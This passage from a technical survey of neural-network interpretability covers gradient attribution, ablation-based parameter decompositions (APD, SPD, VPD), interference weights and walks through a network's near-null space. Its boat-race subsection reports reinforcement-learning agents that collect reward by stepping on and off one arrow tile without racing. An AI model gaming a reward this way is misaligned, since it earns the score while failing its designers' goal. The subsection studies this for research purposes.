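compares the largest neglected term with the estimate. For one attention head in GPT-2, the gradient underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4, and the ratio was 1.32, far above the threshold of 0.3. The sign is far from perfect. In Pythia-410M, that threshold caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 per cent of those it flagged were actually that bad. One could compute a similar ratio for an L3D direction by replacing $\delta$ with the step in the weights.

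The approximation can also fail completely. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between estimated and measured effects in $\pi_{0.5}$, a robot-control model, and concluded that the approximation's reliability depends on the model.

One cause of failure is saturation, where a function is almost flat at the current point but changes substantially elsewhere. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a function that rises by 0.993 as its input goes from 0 to 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at 1. A ReLU neuron that is off is an extreme case, and the two-neuron network has one on the input $x$.

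Attention layers saturate too, as *AtP* (2024) shows for attribution patching. A head converts scores into attention weights with a softmax, so an attention weight of 0.001 changes at a rate of about 0.001 per unit of its score. If the score rises by 6.9, a linear estimate of the new weight is 0.008, but the true value is 0.5. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) shows that, in general, a small attention weight $\alpha$ becomes large only once its score has changed by about $\log(1/\alpha)$.

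This matters for L3D because its language-model test used an attention block, including the query and key matrices that produce the attention scores. The gradient is almost zero for a change to those matrices that would make a head attend to a word it currently ignores, so L3D is likely to miss that change. L3D is better suited to finding what a head does with the words it already attends to.

L3D also does not specify how far to move along a direction, or which way, to switch a computation off, because its directions all have length 1 and an arbitrary sign. Chrisman and colleagues could find the distance by trial in the copying network, but they note that this is harder in more complex models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* avoids the problem by learning components that add up to the weights, which gives each component a definite size and allows a direct test of whether the network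 depends on it.

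## Testing relevance by removing components

A derivative predicts the effect of a small change to a network's weights. If the weights are a sum of components, a cruder test is to remove a component and see whether the output changes. This test, called ablation, involves no approximation, but each run tests only one component or combination of components.

### The definition

Write the trained parameters as a sum of parameter components, $\theta^* = P_1 + \dots + P_C$, and give each component a mask $m_c$ between 0 and 1. The masked network has the parameters

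$$\theta(m) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} m_c P_c.$$

A mask of 1 keeps a component whole, a mask of 0 removes it, and a mask of 0.5 keeps half of it. A set of components is unimportant on an input if the output stays the same for every combination of their masks, with all components outside the set kept whole. This includes combinations that remove the set's components partly or fully, one at a time or together.

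If the output stays the same as $m_c$ goes from 1 to 0, the sensitivity along $P_c$ is zero. Zero sensitivity does not guarantee that the output stays the same, so ablation is the stricter test. In the two-neuron network of the earlier sections, raising $W_{11}$ while lowering $v_1$ three times as fast is a null direction on the input $x = (1, 0)$. Suppose one component consists of only this change, with entries of 1 for $W_{11}$ and $-3$ for $v_1$. Removing a tenth of the component barely changes the output, but removing all of it takes the output from 3 to zero.

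The tests can also disagree about neurons that are off. The second neuron has incoming weights $-1$ and 1 and outgoing weight 5. On the input $(2, 1)$ its pre-activation is $-2 + 1 = -1$, so it is off, the output is 12 and the gradient with respect to $W_{21}$ is zero. If $W_{21}$ is treated as its own component, removing up to half of it leaves the output unchanged, but removing more turns the neuron on, and removing all of it raises the output to 17. On $x$, $W_{21}$ is unimportant because the neuron still outputs zero without it.

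Ablation avoids the problem that rescaling a ReLU neuron changes its sensitivities. Multiplying the neuron's incoming weights by ten also multiplies their components by ten, so removing those components has the same effect as before. But the result depends on how one divides the weights into components.

### Components that cancel

Suppose a network outputs 10, with component $A$ adding 4 and component $B$ subtracting 4. Removing both leaves the output at 10, and so does removing half of each. Removing only $A$ gives 6, and removing only $B$ gives 14. If we only tested removing both at once, we would conclude that both are irrelevant. Under the definition above, both are important because no set containing either of them passes.

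Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, explain why this strictness is necessary. Imagine a collection of expert networks with the same architecture as the network under study, each able to do one of its tasks. Let these be the components $P_1$ to $P_{C-1}$, and define the last one as whatever is left over:

$$P_C = \theta^* - \sum_{c=1}^{C-1} P_c.$$

The components add up to the original network, and on any task a single expert is enough to match the network's performance. But the experts may be unrelated to how the original network works, with the leftover component cancelling them in the sum. Removing only part of the leftover component, or removing all of it but keeping a few irrelevant experts, changes the output, so the decomposition fails the strict test.

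The strict test also lets us combine explanations of single inputs. If one set of components is enough for the first input and another set is enough for the second, the two sets together must work on both, because the test allows unimportant components to be added back.

### Estimating the effect from gradients

Braun and colleagues published this definition in January 2025, together with a method called attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). They describe the requirement in terms of ablation curves. Along such a curve, the components that an input does not need fall steadily from full strength to zero, each at its own pace, and the output should stay roughly the same throughout. There are far too many curves to check, so APD estimates the effect of removing a component from the Jacobian:

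$$A_c(x) = \frac{\|J(x)\,P_c\|}{\sqrt{k}},$$

where $k$ is the number of outputs. Apart from the factor of $\sqrt k$, this is the sensitivity along $P_c$ multiplied by the component's length. APD therefore relies on derivatives to decide which components matter, and in the examples above it would wrongly give a score of zero to the trade on $x$ and to $W_{21}$ on $(2, 1)$.

Training adjusts the components towards three goals: they should add up to the original weights, the few with the highest scores should reproduce the output by themselves, and each should have low rank. The method recovered the expected components in three kinds of toy network, including one that approximates 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. In that network, removing random combinations of inactive components made little difference to the output.

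APD does not scale, because every component has as many entries as the network has parameters. For a network with 67 million parameters, ten thousand components would contain 670 billion numbers. The user also has to choose in advance how many components to keep active, and only a narrow range of settings gave the right answer.

The approach also assumes that a network's mechanisms add up in parameter space, so that removing one leaves the others intact. Braun and colleagues call this parameter linearity. It approximately holds in their toy networks, and they regard whether it holds in larger ones as an empirical question.

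### Learning what to keep

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), published in June 2025, addressed these practical problems. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one matrices $U_c V_c^\top$, called subcomponents. For a 768 × 768 matrix, one subcomponent takes 1,536 numbers, compared with 589,824 for the full matrix. The number of subcomponents can exceed the rank of the matrix, which allows for computations in superposition. A mechanism that needs a rank above one or spans several layers has to be assembled from subcomponents that are active together.

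SPD replaces the gradient score with a learned one. A small auxiliary network predicts the causal importance $g_c(x)$ of each subcomponent, a number from 0 to 1 that says how much of it must stay. (Here $g$ does not stand for a gradient.) The mask is then

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1.$$

A subcomponent's mask can take any value from its importance to 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 therefore always stays whole, while one with an importance of 0 can be partly or completely removed. SPD draws each $r_c$ at random, runs the network with the masked weights and compares the result with the original network's output. Over many training steps, this samples the combinations of partial removals that the definition covers.

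The training loss has four terms. One makes the subcomponents add up to the original weights. Two penalise changes in the output under random masks, one when all matrices are masked at once and the other when one matrix is masked at a time. Setting every importance to 1 would satisfy these three terms, so the fourth penalises importances above zero. The number of active subcomponents doesn't need to be fixed in advance, although the strength of this penalty influences it.

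In small copying networks like those Elhage and colleagues built, SPD's subcomponents pointed in almost exactly the same directions as the true weights, and their lengths were within about 3 per cent of the true lengths. APD's components were about 10 per cent too short. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* also describes a version with an extra two-by-two identity matrix in the middle. SPD had 20 subcomponents available for that matrix and used only two, the minimum for a matrix of rank two. APD failed to decompose this network correctly.

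The two methods decompose the network with 50 neurons differently. APD split the matrix that carries the neurons' activations to the output into about 100 components, one for each function. SPD split it into 50 subcomponents that act together as a single block. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* attributes APD's result to a poor choice of how many components to keep active. But SPD also gave roughly one subcomponent per function when the penalty on importances was too strong. The same researchers later found that this splitting largely disappears if masks cannot become negative, as they could in the original method. Without a known answer to check against, it would have been hard to tell which decomposition was right.

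### Looking for the worst combination

Random masks can miss damaging combinations. Suppose 1,000 subcomponents each have almost no effect on an output number, half adding 0.01 and half subtracting 0.01. Random masks typically change the output by about 0.09, but removing only the subcomponents that subtract raises it by 5.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues report that training with random masks alone produced decompositions for which an adversary could find masks that made the output worse than random. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), keeps the mask rule but also searches for the most damaging values of $r_c$. It repeatedly moves them in the direction that increases the KL divergence from the original output, and resets any value that leaves the range from 0 to 1. During training, the adversary takes three steps per batch of text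 and carries its values over to the next batch, which saves compute. During evaluation, it starts over, takes more steps and must use the same values for every text in the batch.

The subcomponents need not add up exactly to the original weights. VPD puts the difference for each matrix into a leftover component $\Delta$, which always has an importance of zero, so the adversary can remove any part of it. The full loss is

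$$\mathcal{L} = \beta_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \beta_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{stoch}} + \beta_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{imp}} + \beta_4\mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}} + \beta_5\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}.$$

| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ | Change in the output under the most damaging masks found |
| $\mathcal{L}_{\text{stoch}}$ | Change in the output under random masks |
| $\mathcal{L}_{\text{imp}}$ | The sum of $g_c^p$, averaged over token positions |
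| $\mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}}$ | Subcomponents that are important at many token positions |
| $\mathcal{L}_\Delta$ | The mean squared entry of the leftover components |

The first two terms have equal weight. The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. When $p$ is small, the third term approximates the number of subcomponents with nonzero importance.

The frequency term is necessary because a single rank-one matrix can serve two unrelated computations, such as one when $V_c^\top a$ is strongly positive and another when it is strongly negative. Splitting such a matrix in two does not lower $\mathcal{L}_{\text{imp}}$, since one half or the other is still important each time. For a subcomponent that is fully important at $n$ positions in a batch, the frequency penalty is proportional to $n\log_2(1+n)$. This expression is about 10,240 for $n = 1{,}024$, but totals about 9,220 for two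 subcomponents with 512 positions each, so splitting lowers the penalty by about a tenth. Bushnaq and colleagues are not confident that this is the best measure of simplicity, but it worked well enough in practice.

### A decomposed language model

They applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed its 24 attention and feedforward matrices, which hold about 28 million of the parameters, but not the matrices that convert tokens to activations and back. Of 38,912 subcomponents, 9,972 were in use at the end of training, meaning their average importance was above one millionth. On average, a token position needed 205 of those in use, or 2.1 per cent.

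Some matrices were surprisingly simple. The second layer's query matrix can have a rank of up to 768, but only 15 of its subcomponents were in use. One of them, whose weights were spread over several attention heads, was important on 97 per cent of tokens. It worked with a similarly common key subcomponent to direct attention to recent tokens. Of the query subcomponents that the researchers removed, only this one greatly reduced attention to recent tokens when removed.

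The table gives the model's average loss per token on new text under different masks, with the leftover components removed. The last column shows what percentage of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Masks | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents kept | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
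| Only importances above 0 kept | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only importances above 0.1 kept | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Importances used as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only importances above 0.5 kept | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Removing the subcomponents assigned zero importance raises the loss from 2.72 to 2.94, so together they still have some effect. Random masks raise the loss less because they leave these subcomponents at half strength on average.

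The number of subcomponents in use hardly depends on how many are available. In four runs with between half and four times the original number available, between 6,500 and 7,000 were in use, though these runs used a slightly different criterion for being in use. Transcoders, which imitate a layer with a wider and sparser network, used nearly all of their extra units. VPD also lost less performance than transcoders for a given number of active parts, but that advantage disappeared when both were trained on matching objectives.

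### Changing the model by hand

If a subcomponent has the role it seems to have, we should be able to predict the effect of changing it. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, with the letter "o" after the eyes. The eyes are often a colon, which also appears in ordinary text, so a rule that always puts "o" after a colon would not work.

The researchers found six subcomponents in the third layer that respond to the start of an emoticon and little else, and edited one of them. They kept $V_c$, the direction it reads, and replaced $U_c$, the direction it writes, with a vector that raises the logit for "o". The edited model then predicted "o" after an emoticon's eyes, with limited side effects.

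For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues fine-tuned the same matrix with LoRA, a standard method that trains a low-rank addition to the weights. With ten training examples, LoRA had smaller side effects than the manual edit on text near emoticons but larger ones on other text. With 947 examples, its side effects were smaller on both. They call their example cherry-picked, since few tasks have subcomponents so clearly specific to them. They suggest that such edits could be useful where labelled training data is scarce.

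Goodfire's *Paper Summary* presents the edit as a demonstration that VPD identifies real computational machinery. The edit is good evidence that $V_c$ detects emoticons. But it discards $U_c$, so it provides little evidence about what the subcomponent originally did with that information. Any other direction that detected emoticons equally well might have worked too.

In *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, results improved as soon as training switched to a single subcomponent whose description mentioned only German. This is also encouraging, but it is only one case.

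### Stronger adversaries

The decomposition's clearest weakness is that an adversarial search can find masks that badly damage the model's output, even though they change only the parts of the weights that the importance predictor marked as dispensable. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give at most about 10.8, so the masks found after 160 and 320 steps made the model much worse than uniform guessing.

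Bushnaq and colleagues reply that requiring complete robustness is too strict. In a network with superposition, many unused computations each add a little noise, which normally cancels out. An adversary can remove the negative contributions and keep the positive ones, as in the example with 1,000 subcomponents, so the noise no longer cancels. This doesn't show that the network uses all of those subcomponents on that input. They propose a more practical standard, that the decomposition should survive the removals people are likely to make when they study or edit a model.

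This answer is reasonable for noise specific to one input, but the evaluation makes the adversary use the same values for 128 texts at once to stop it from exploiting such noise. The adversary may still exploit some of it, since it has tens of thousands of values to adjust and the batch has only 65,536 token positions. Even so, a collapse this severe suggests that the decomposition has systematic flaws too. Bushnaq and colleagues think much more robustness is achievable.

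The problem may arise partly because the test treats subcomponents separately even when they belong to one mechanism. Two rank-one pieces of a larger component can cancel each other, and the adversary can remove just one. Grouping them during training would make the test less strict, but nobody yet knows how much this would help.

### The missing performance

When only the subcomponents with nonzero importance remain, the model performs no better than the original did after 12 per cent of its training. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the drop in performance, because a model improves slowly late in training. For example, keeping all the subcomponents and removing only the leftovers raises the loss by just 0.01, but the model then performs no better than the original did after 82 per cent of its training.

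The only comparable figure Bushnaq and colleagues know of comes from GPT-4, where replacing the activations of a single layer with a sparse reconstruction, built from a dictionary of 16 million directions, recovered 10 per cent. VPD decomposes every layer and recovers between 8 and 27 per cent, depending on the masks. The models differ so much in size and training that the comparison shows only that VPD's figure is not unusually low.

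The average loss does not show where performance got worse. A small rise could come from slightly worse predictions everywhere or from a few rare abilities disappearing entirely.

They could easily have improved the figures by using the importances themselves as masks when training the model to match the original output. They chose not to, because a decomposition can do well on that measure without capturing how the original model works.

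### Components that back each other up

Cancellation makes components look irrelevant when they are removed together, whereas components that can replace each other look irrelevant when removed separately. Suppose two components each supply a signal of 4, and the next layer's output depends only on whether the total is at least 4. Removing either component changes nothing, but removing both changes the output. Interpretability researchers call this kind of replacement self-repair when later parts of a model compensate for the loss of an earlier part.

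The definition partly deals with this. The two components cannot both be unimportant, because the adversary could then remove both. But the definition allows either one to be unimportant as long as the other stays, so the choice between them is arbitrary. The penalty on importances encourages VPD to mark only one as important, and anyone reading the result could miss the backup.

One example from Bushnaq and colleagues bears on self-repair, although they do not study it directly. Given the text "< u , v", the model assigns a probability of 0.547 to a closing angle bracket. Removing one of two feedforward subcomponents lowers this to 0.158, removing the other lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. In log-odds, the separate removals lower the prediction by 1.9 and 1.3, and the joint removal lowers it by 3.2. The separate effects add up to the joint effect, so there is no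 sign that either subcomponent backs up the other. One pair is little evidence about the rest of the model.

The same example shows that a weaker test can mislead. The researchers searched for a small set of subcomponents that predicts the bracket when everything else is removed, and found one with 14. It failed completely when an adversary could restore parts of what they had removed. A larger set withstood an adversary. When everything outside that set was removed, also removing the second layer's attention outputs seemed to have no effect, and the bracket's probability stayed at nearly 1. In the original model, removing those outputs cut the probability from 0.547 to 0.015.

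A subcomponent can also have low importance even though it responds strongly to the activations, because later subcomponents suppress its effect. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also measure how strongly each subcomponent responds, using $\|U_c\|\,V_c^\top a$, whether or not the response reaches the output.

### The importance predictor

Nobody can test every subcomponent at every position, so the reported importances are predictions. In SPD, each predictor was a tiny network that took one number as input. In VPD, a single eight-layer transformer takes as input the activations that enter all 24 matrices and predicts every importance together. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model it describes. Unlike the language model, it can also use later tokens, which helps because a subcomponent may matter at one position only through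 its effect on a later prediction.

A predictor this powerful could perform part of the model's computation itself by choosing which subcomponents to keep. In the bracket example, masks chosen for that prompt produced a probability of nearly 1, while the original model gives 0.547. The adversary limits such shortcuts by restoring subcomponents that the predictor selects for removal, but how well this works depends on how strong the adversary is.

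The predictor can also be wrong, in which case the predicted importance differs from what ablation would show. In their case studies of individual prompts, Bushnaq and colleagues avoided this problem by optimising the importances directly for each prompt. For the model as a whole, they hope that better predictors will help. They would also like to replace the nearly binary importances with a scale that shows how much accuracy the model loses without each subcomponent.

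### Weights that affect the output and weights that help

All three methods compare the ablated network with the original, so they can show that the output depends on a component, but not whether the component improves it. In an Anthropic study, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured the two separately.

They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and rewrote it as direct connections between interpretable units, such as input tokens and output tokens, whose strengths they call virtual weights. Each virtual weight is a product of the model's matrices, so there are far more of them (about 331 million) than parameters. Because so many connections pass through only 256 dimensions, they cannot all have their ideal values. Some connections, called interference weights, are therefore useless or even harmful by-products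 of others.

A virtual weight's effectiveness is an estimate of the KL divergence that removing it would cause, averaged over text. If a weight $w$ leads to an output token with probability $p$, and $s$ is the activity of the unit at its source,

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac12\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p\,(1-p)\big].$$

A large weight can have little effect if the token it favours is always very unlikely. With $s = 1$, a weight of 2 towards a token with probability 0.001 has an effectiveness of about 0.002. A weight of 1 towards a token with probability 0.3 has an effectiveness of about 0.105, more than fifty times as large.

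Helpfulness is the average rise in training loss from removing the weight. Removing the second weight in this example raises the loss by 0.79 when its token is correct and lowers it by 0.21 when it is not. The weight is therefore helpful if its token is correct more than 21 per cent of the time and harmful otherwise, but its effectiveness is the same in both cases.

For instance, the model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" promotes the output token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Any effect this weight has is harmful, but other parts of the model outweigh it, and its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness moves "utions" far down the list and brings "E" to second place.

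Across the whole model, removing the least effective 70 per cent of the virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.07. Choosing which weights to remove by their size instead raised the loss much more. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 48 per cent were helpful on average and about 40 per cent harmful, though many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The combined effect of the helpful weights on the loss was about 13 times that of the harmful ones. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, while moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful.

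Effectiveness therefore predicts usefulness well at the top of the list but poorly in the middle. The same is probably true of causal importance, which also measures an effect on the output. It counts a component that consistently makes predictions worse as important, which is correct when explaining what the network does. Finding out what the network has usefully learned also requires measuring how removing the component changes the loss.

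The comparison with ablation methods is limited because removing one virtual weight does not correspond to any change in the model's actual parameters, since the same matrices produce millions of others. Effectiveness also relies on a second-order approximation and averages over text, so it can understate the importance of a connection that matters only rarely. But Turner and colleagues expect similar interference between the components that APD and VPD find, since a component in one layer can write to directions that a later component reads even if the two never work together. A strong connection calculated only from two components' weights is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it.

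## What can change when the outputs do not

A network can work differently after a change to its weights even if its outputs on the probe set stay the same. The change may alter the outputs on other inputs, or it may preserve the outputs on every input but alter the internal computation that produces them. The two-neuron network from the earlier sections, with $x = (1,0)$ and $x' = (0,1)$ as its probe set, shows how both can happen.

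| Network | Outputs on $x$ and $x'$ | Output on $(1,2)$ | Hidden activations on $x$ and $x'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 and 11 | 20 | $(1, 0)$ and $(2, 1)$ |
| $W_{12}$ raised to 3.67, $W_{22}$ lowered to 0 | 3 and 11 | 25 | $(1, 0)$ and $(3.67, 0)$ |
| First neuron rescaled by 0.1 | 3 and 11 | 20 | $(0.1, 0)$ and $(0.2, 1)$ |

The trade between $W_{12}$ and $W_{22}$ does not change the output on either probe input, but it changes how the network computes 11. The second neuron contributed 5 of the 11 before the trade and contributes nothing after it. The trade also changes the output on $(1,2)$, which is outside the probe set.

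Rescaling preserves the output on every input, and few people would say it changes the computation. Yet it lowers the cosine similarity between the hidden activations for $x$ and $x'$ from 0.89 to 0.20. Someone comparing activations could therefore infer a change of mechanism where there is hardly any.

### Walking through the near-null space

A single small step along a null direction cannot change much inside a network. Huang and colleagues take hundreds of steps. Their method, Hessian Null Space Continuation, repeats the following:

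1. Take a small step within the near-null space.
2. Run a few steps of gradient descent on the behavioural loss, to bring the outputs back towards the original ones.
3. If the loss is still above a set limit, undo the step, reduce the step size and recompute the near-null space at the current weights.

The two-neuron network on $x$ alone shows why the output must be corrected and the null direction recomputed after each step. A step along the null direction $(1, -3)$ takes $W_{11}$ and $v_1$ to $(1.1, 2.7)$ and lowers the output from 3 to 2.97. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 then moves the weights to about $(1.108, 2.703)$ and raises the output to about 2.996. The null direction there is proportional to about $(1, -2.44)$, so the next step has to go in a slightly different direction. Repeating the procedure keeps the weights close to the curve $W_{11}v_1 = 3$.

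A walk can go in a random direction or towards some goal, such as a large difference from the original's activations. For a goal $\varphi$, the step is

$$d = (I + H/\mu)^{-1}\,\nabla\varphi.$$

This is the projection described in the section on measurement. It keeps the flat part of a vector, so the walk moves toward the goal mainly along flat directions.

In tests on small recurrent networks, this projection contributed most to preserving the network's function. Without it, the network stopped performing its task within a few dozen steps, even with gradient descent still being used to restore the outputs. Restoration alone was less effective. In random walks with the largest steps, twelve rounds of restoration per step only reduced the final task loss from 6.6 to 3.6 times its original value. Taking smaller steps preserved the function better.

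### Recurrent networks that store three bits

Huang and colleagues first applied the method to the 64-unit recurrent networks whose full spectrum they computed. Each network has three input channels, which carry occasional pulses of $+1$ or $-1$, and three outputs, which must hold the value of the last pulse on the matching channel, so there are eight possible memory states. A trained network stores each state as a fixed point, a pattern of activity that stays the same while there is no input. The eight fixed points form the corners of a cube.

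One random walk led to a network without the original's eight fixed points. Its hidden activity kept drifting when there was no input, but each memory state had its own region of activity, and most of the drift was in directions that the output weights do not transmit. Walks that Huang and colleagues steered away from the original network also changed the number of fixed points. All the networks still performed the task with over 99.9 per cent accuracy.

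This is the best evidence that a network's internal computation can change while its behaviour on a task stays almost the same. This evidence does not depend on a similarity score, and a change of coordinates for the hidden states could not make a fixed point disappear. The random walks ended about as far from the original network in representations and dynamics as independently trained networks are from each other. The steered walks went further while changing the weights less. Resuming ordinary training from the steered endpoints did not lead back to the original solution.

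The outputs did not stay exactly the same, though. The original training stopped once the mean squared error was below 0.00005, while the walks could raise it to 0.01. For outputs of $\pm 1$, that allows a typical error of 0.1 instead of 0.007. Some of the freedom seen in the walks may come from this looser limit.

The networks also behaved differently under conditions not covered in training. Huang and colleagues had steered one network towards different representations, and it recovered less well when they disturbed its hidden activity. Another, steered towards different dynamics, gradually lost its memory during long periods without input. As the pulses became weaker, this network and the one at the end of the random walk began making errors before the original did.

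### A vision transformer with different representations

The larger test used a vision transformer with 22 million parameters and measured similarity by centred kernel alignment (CKA). To compute it, one takes the activations of a layer for a set of images, subtracts their mean, and records the inner product for every pair of images in a matrix. If $K$ and $L$ are the matrices for two layers,

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\|K\|_F\,\|L\|_F}.$$

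Huang and colleagues kept the logits on 512 photographs close to their original values while steering their walk through parameter space to reduce the highest centered kernel alignment (CKA) between any layer of the new network and any layer of the original. A CKA of 1 means that two representations agree up to rotation and overall scale.

The weights moved by only 1.3 per cent of their norm. Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than 1 per cent, though the walk used no ImageNet images. Yet seven other trained models, and even an untrained transformer, had representations more similar to the original's than the new network's were.

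Damage to the network doesn't explain the low similarity. Random weight noise that reduced accuracy by as much as the walk did left CKA above 0.98, and noise that reduced accuracy to chance still left CKA well above its value at the walk's endpoint. The endpoint network also agreed with the original on individual images about as well as, and generally better than, networks made by repeating the original's last stage of training with a different random seed.

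However, the comparison with an untrained network depends on the choice of score. In a second set of walks, Huang and colleagues steered to lower the fraction of each image's ten nearest neighbours that two networks share. The endpoints scored lower than every trained model on this measure but higher than an untrained one.

CKA has several known weaknesses. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an experiment in which moving one example's representation reduced the CKA between two otherwise identical representations almost to zero. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that CKA can fall when all the distances between examples stretch but keep their order, which leaves every example's nearest neighbours the same. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) adds that CKA's numerical values have no intuitive meaning. A walk that minimises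 CKA is likely to lower the score through such weaknesses where possible. However, the nearest-neighbour score also fell during the CKA-steered walks, although the walks did not target it, and both scores fell on photographs outside the probe set.

Fixed outputs also limit how much the last layer's features can change, because the logits are a linear function of those features. If the 1,000 logits stay the same and the output matrix uses every feature dimension, the new features must be a linear transformation of the old ones, up to a constant shift. The final features therefore still contain the information the original network used to classify the probe images, but stretched or mixed in a way that CKA measures as a large difference. Earlier layers can change more freely, but changing the first block's features reduced accuracy more for each unit of similarity lost.

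Another walk, steered towards high similarity, raised the same transformer's average CKA with a larger one from 0.78 to 0.96, while 96 per cent of its predictions on the probe images stayed the same. Huang and colleagues conclude that the task doesn't determine how similar two trained networks are. They also steered walks to change how well a network's features predict recordings from monkey visual cortex. For the 22-million-parameter transformer, this score ranged from 0.546 to 0.627 with the logits almost unchanged. That range is slightly wider than the spread across seven architectures.

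These results show that many small steps, each of which barely changes the outputs, can add up to a large internal change. They don't show that a typical null direction of the original network changes its mechanism, because all of these networks were reached by long walks, and most of the walks had a steering objective.

### Symmetries can rearrange representations too

A network's representations can change without any change in its outputs. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) applied an invertible linear transformation to the hidden activations of a small digit classifier and the inverse transformation to the next weight matrix. The predictions were identical, but about 28 per cent of nearest neighbours in the hidden layer changed.

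Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, work out how far this freedom goes in networks with one hidden layer. If $v_j$ lists the activations of neuron $j$ on all the probe inputs, the matrix of inner products between inputs is a sum with one term per neuron:

$$H^\top H = \sum_j v_j v_j^\top.$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of hidden activations, not the Hessian. Rescaling a ReLU neuron by a factor $\alpha$ multiplies its term by $\alpha^2$. Adding a neuron with outgoing weights of zero adds a term unrelated to the output. Duplicating a neuron and splitting its outgoing weights between the copies doubles its term. Theiss and colleagues prove that the symmetries they consider affect the hidden activations only through combinations of scaling, adding and duplicating features.

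Wider networks allow more such changes. Suppose we compare a ReLU network's similarity matrix on ten images with another matrix, perhaps from brain recordings. If the images are affinely independent (as ten images with many pixels almost always are), adding 44 neurons beyond those the function needs is enough to bring the correlation between the two matrices as close as we like to either 1 or $-1$ without changing the function.

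Conversely, *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026), which studies deep linear networks, points out that changes to later layers alone can alter a network's function while an earlier layer's representation stays the same. In the two-neuron network, changing only the outgoing weights $v$ would do this. A similarity score on hidden activations therefore can't establish on its own whether two networks compute the same function, or whether they compute it in the same way.

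Some measurements depend on which coordinates describe the activations. In *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, Karasan (2026) examined a standard method for choosing how many dimensions of a representation to keep. The method compares the data with a copy in which each coordinate has been shuffled separately, so rotating the data can change the result. In one control experiment, rotation changed the chosen number of dimensions in 1,141 of 1,200 cases, even though it left the spectrum of the activations unchanged.

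For interpretability, this makes removal tests and disturbances more informative than similarity scores. Removing a rescaled neuron or doubling its input has the same effect on the network's output as it did before the rescaling. But the recurrent networks without fixed points responded differently to disturbances, which is better evidence that they work differently.

### Holding a reward fixed instead of the outputs

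Huang and colleagues give an example of reward hacking, where an agent collects reward without doing what its designers wanted. In their boat-race task, an agent moves around a small square track, earning 3 points each time it enters one of four arrow tiles clockwise and losing 1 point for every move. A full lap takes eight moves and earns $4 \times 3 - 8 = 4$ points. Stepping on and off a single arrow takes two moves and earns $3 - 2 = 1$ point. Both strategies earn half a point per move, but the second makes no progress around the track.

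Ten agents had learned to circle the track. Each was the starting point for a walk to find a policy that took different actions but earned a similar number of points. Three of the ten walks ended with an agent stepping on and off one arrow.

These walks changed the agent's outputs, which are its action probabilities, as much as possible while holding fixed only an estimate of the points, which Huang and colleagues call the proxy return. The result shows that the scoring rule allows two very different behaviours and that a walk can lead from one to the other. It doesn't show that an agent could start reward hacking while its outputs stay the same. Huang and colleagues had trained the original agents on actual progress around the track, because agents trained on the points alone found the exploit by themselves.

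The results of a walk on the vision transformer depend on which quantity the walk preserves. Huang and colleagues used 512 labelled images to run walks that held fixed either every logit, the loss on each image, or only the average loss. The table compares the walks at the point where the highest CKA with the original had fallen to 0.4.

| Held fixed | Number of constraints | Predictions unchanged on the same images |
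|---|---|---|
| Every logit | 512,000 | 99.3% |
| Loss on each image | 512 | 87.5% |
| Average loss | 1 | 79.3% |

The boat-race walks resemble the last row, since they also hold a single average fixed.

### Inputs outside the probe set

A parameter change that leaves every output on the probe set fixed can still change outputs on other inputs. Miani, Roy and Hauberg (2024), in *Bayes without Underfitting*, give the exact condition for a network's linear approximation. Random movement in the null space never changes the outputs on the training data, but it changes the output on a new input if at least one of that input's gradients is not a linear combination of the gradients on the training inputs.

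In the two-neuron network, the gradients on $x$ and $x'$ are $(3,0,0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,3,0,5,2,1)$. The gradient on $(0,2)$ is $(0,6,0,10,4,2)$, twice the gradient on $x'$, so null directions have no first-order effect on the output there. The gradient on $(1,2)$ is $(3,6,5,10,5,1)$, which is not a linear combination of the first two gradients because its third entry, for $W_{21}$, is 5 and theirs are both 0.

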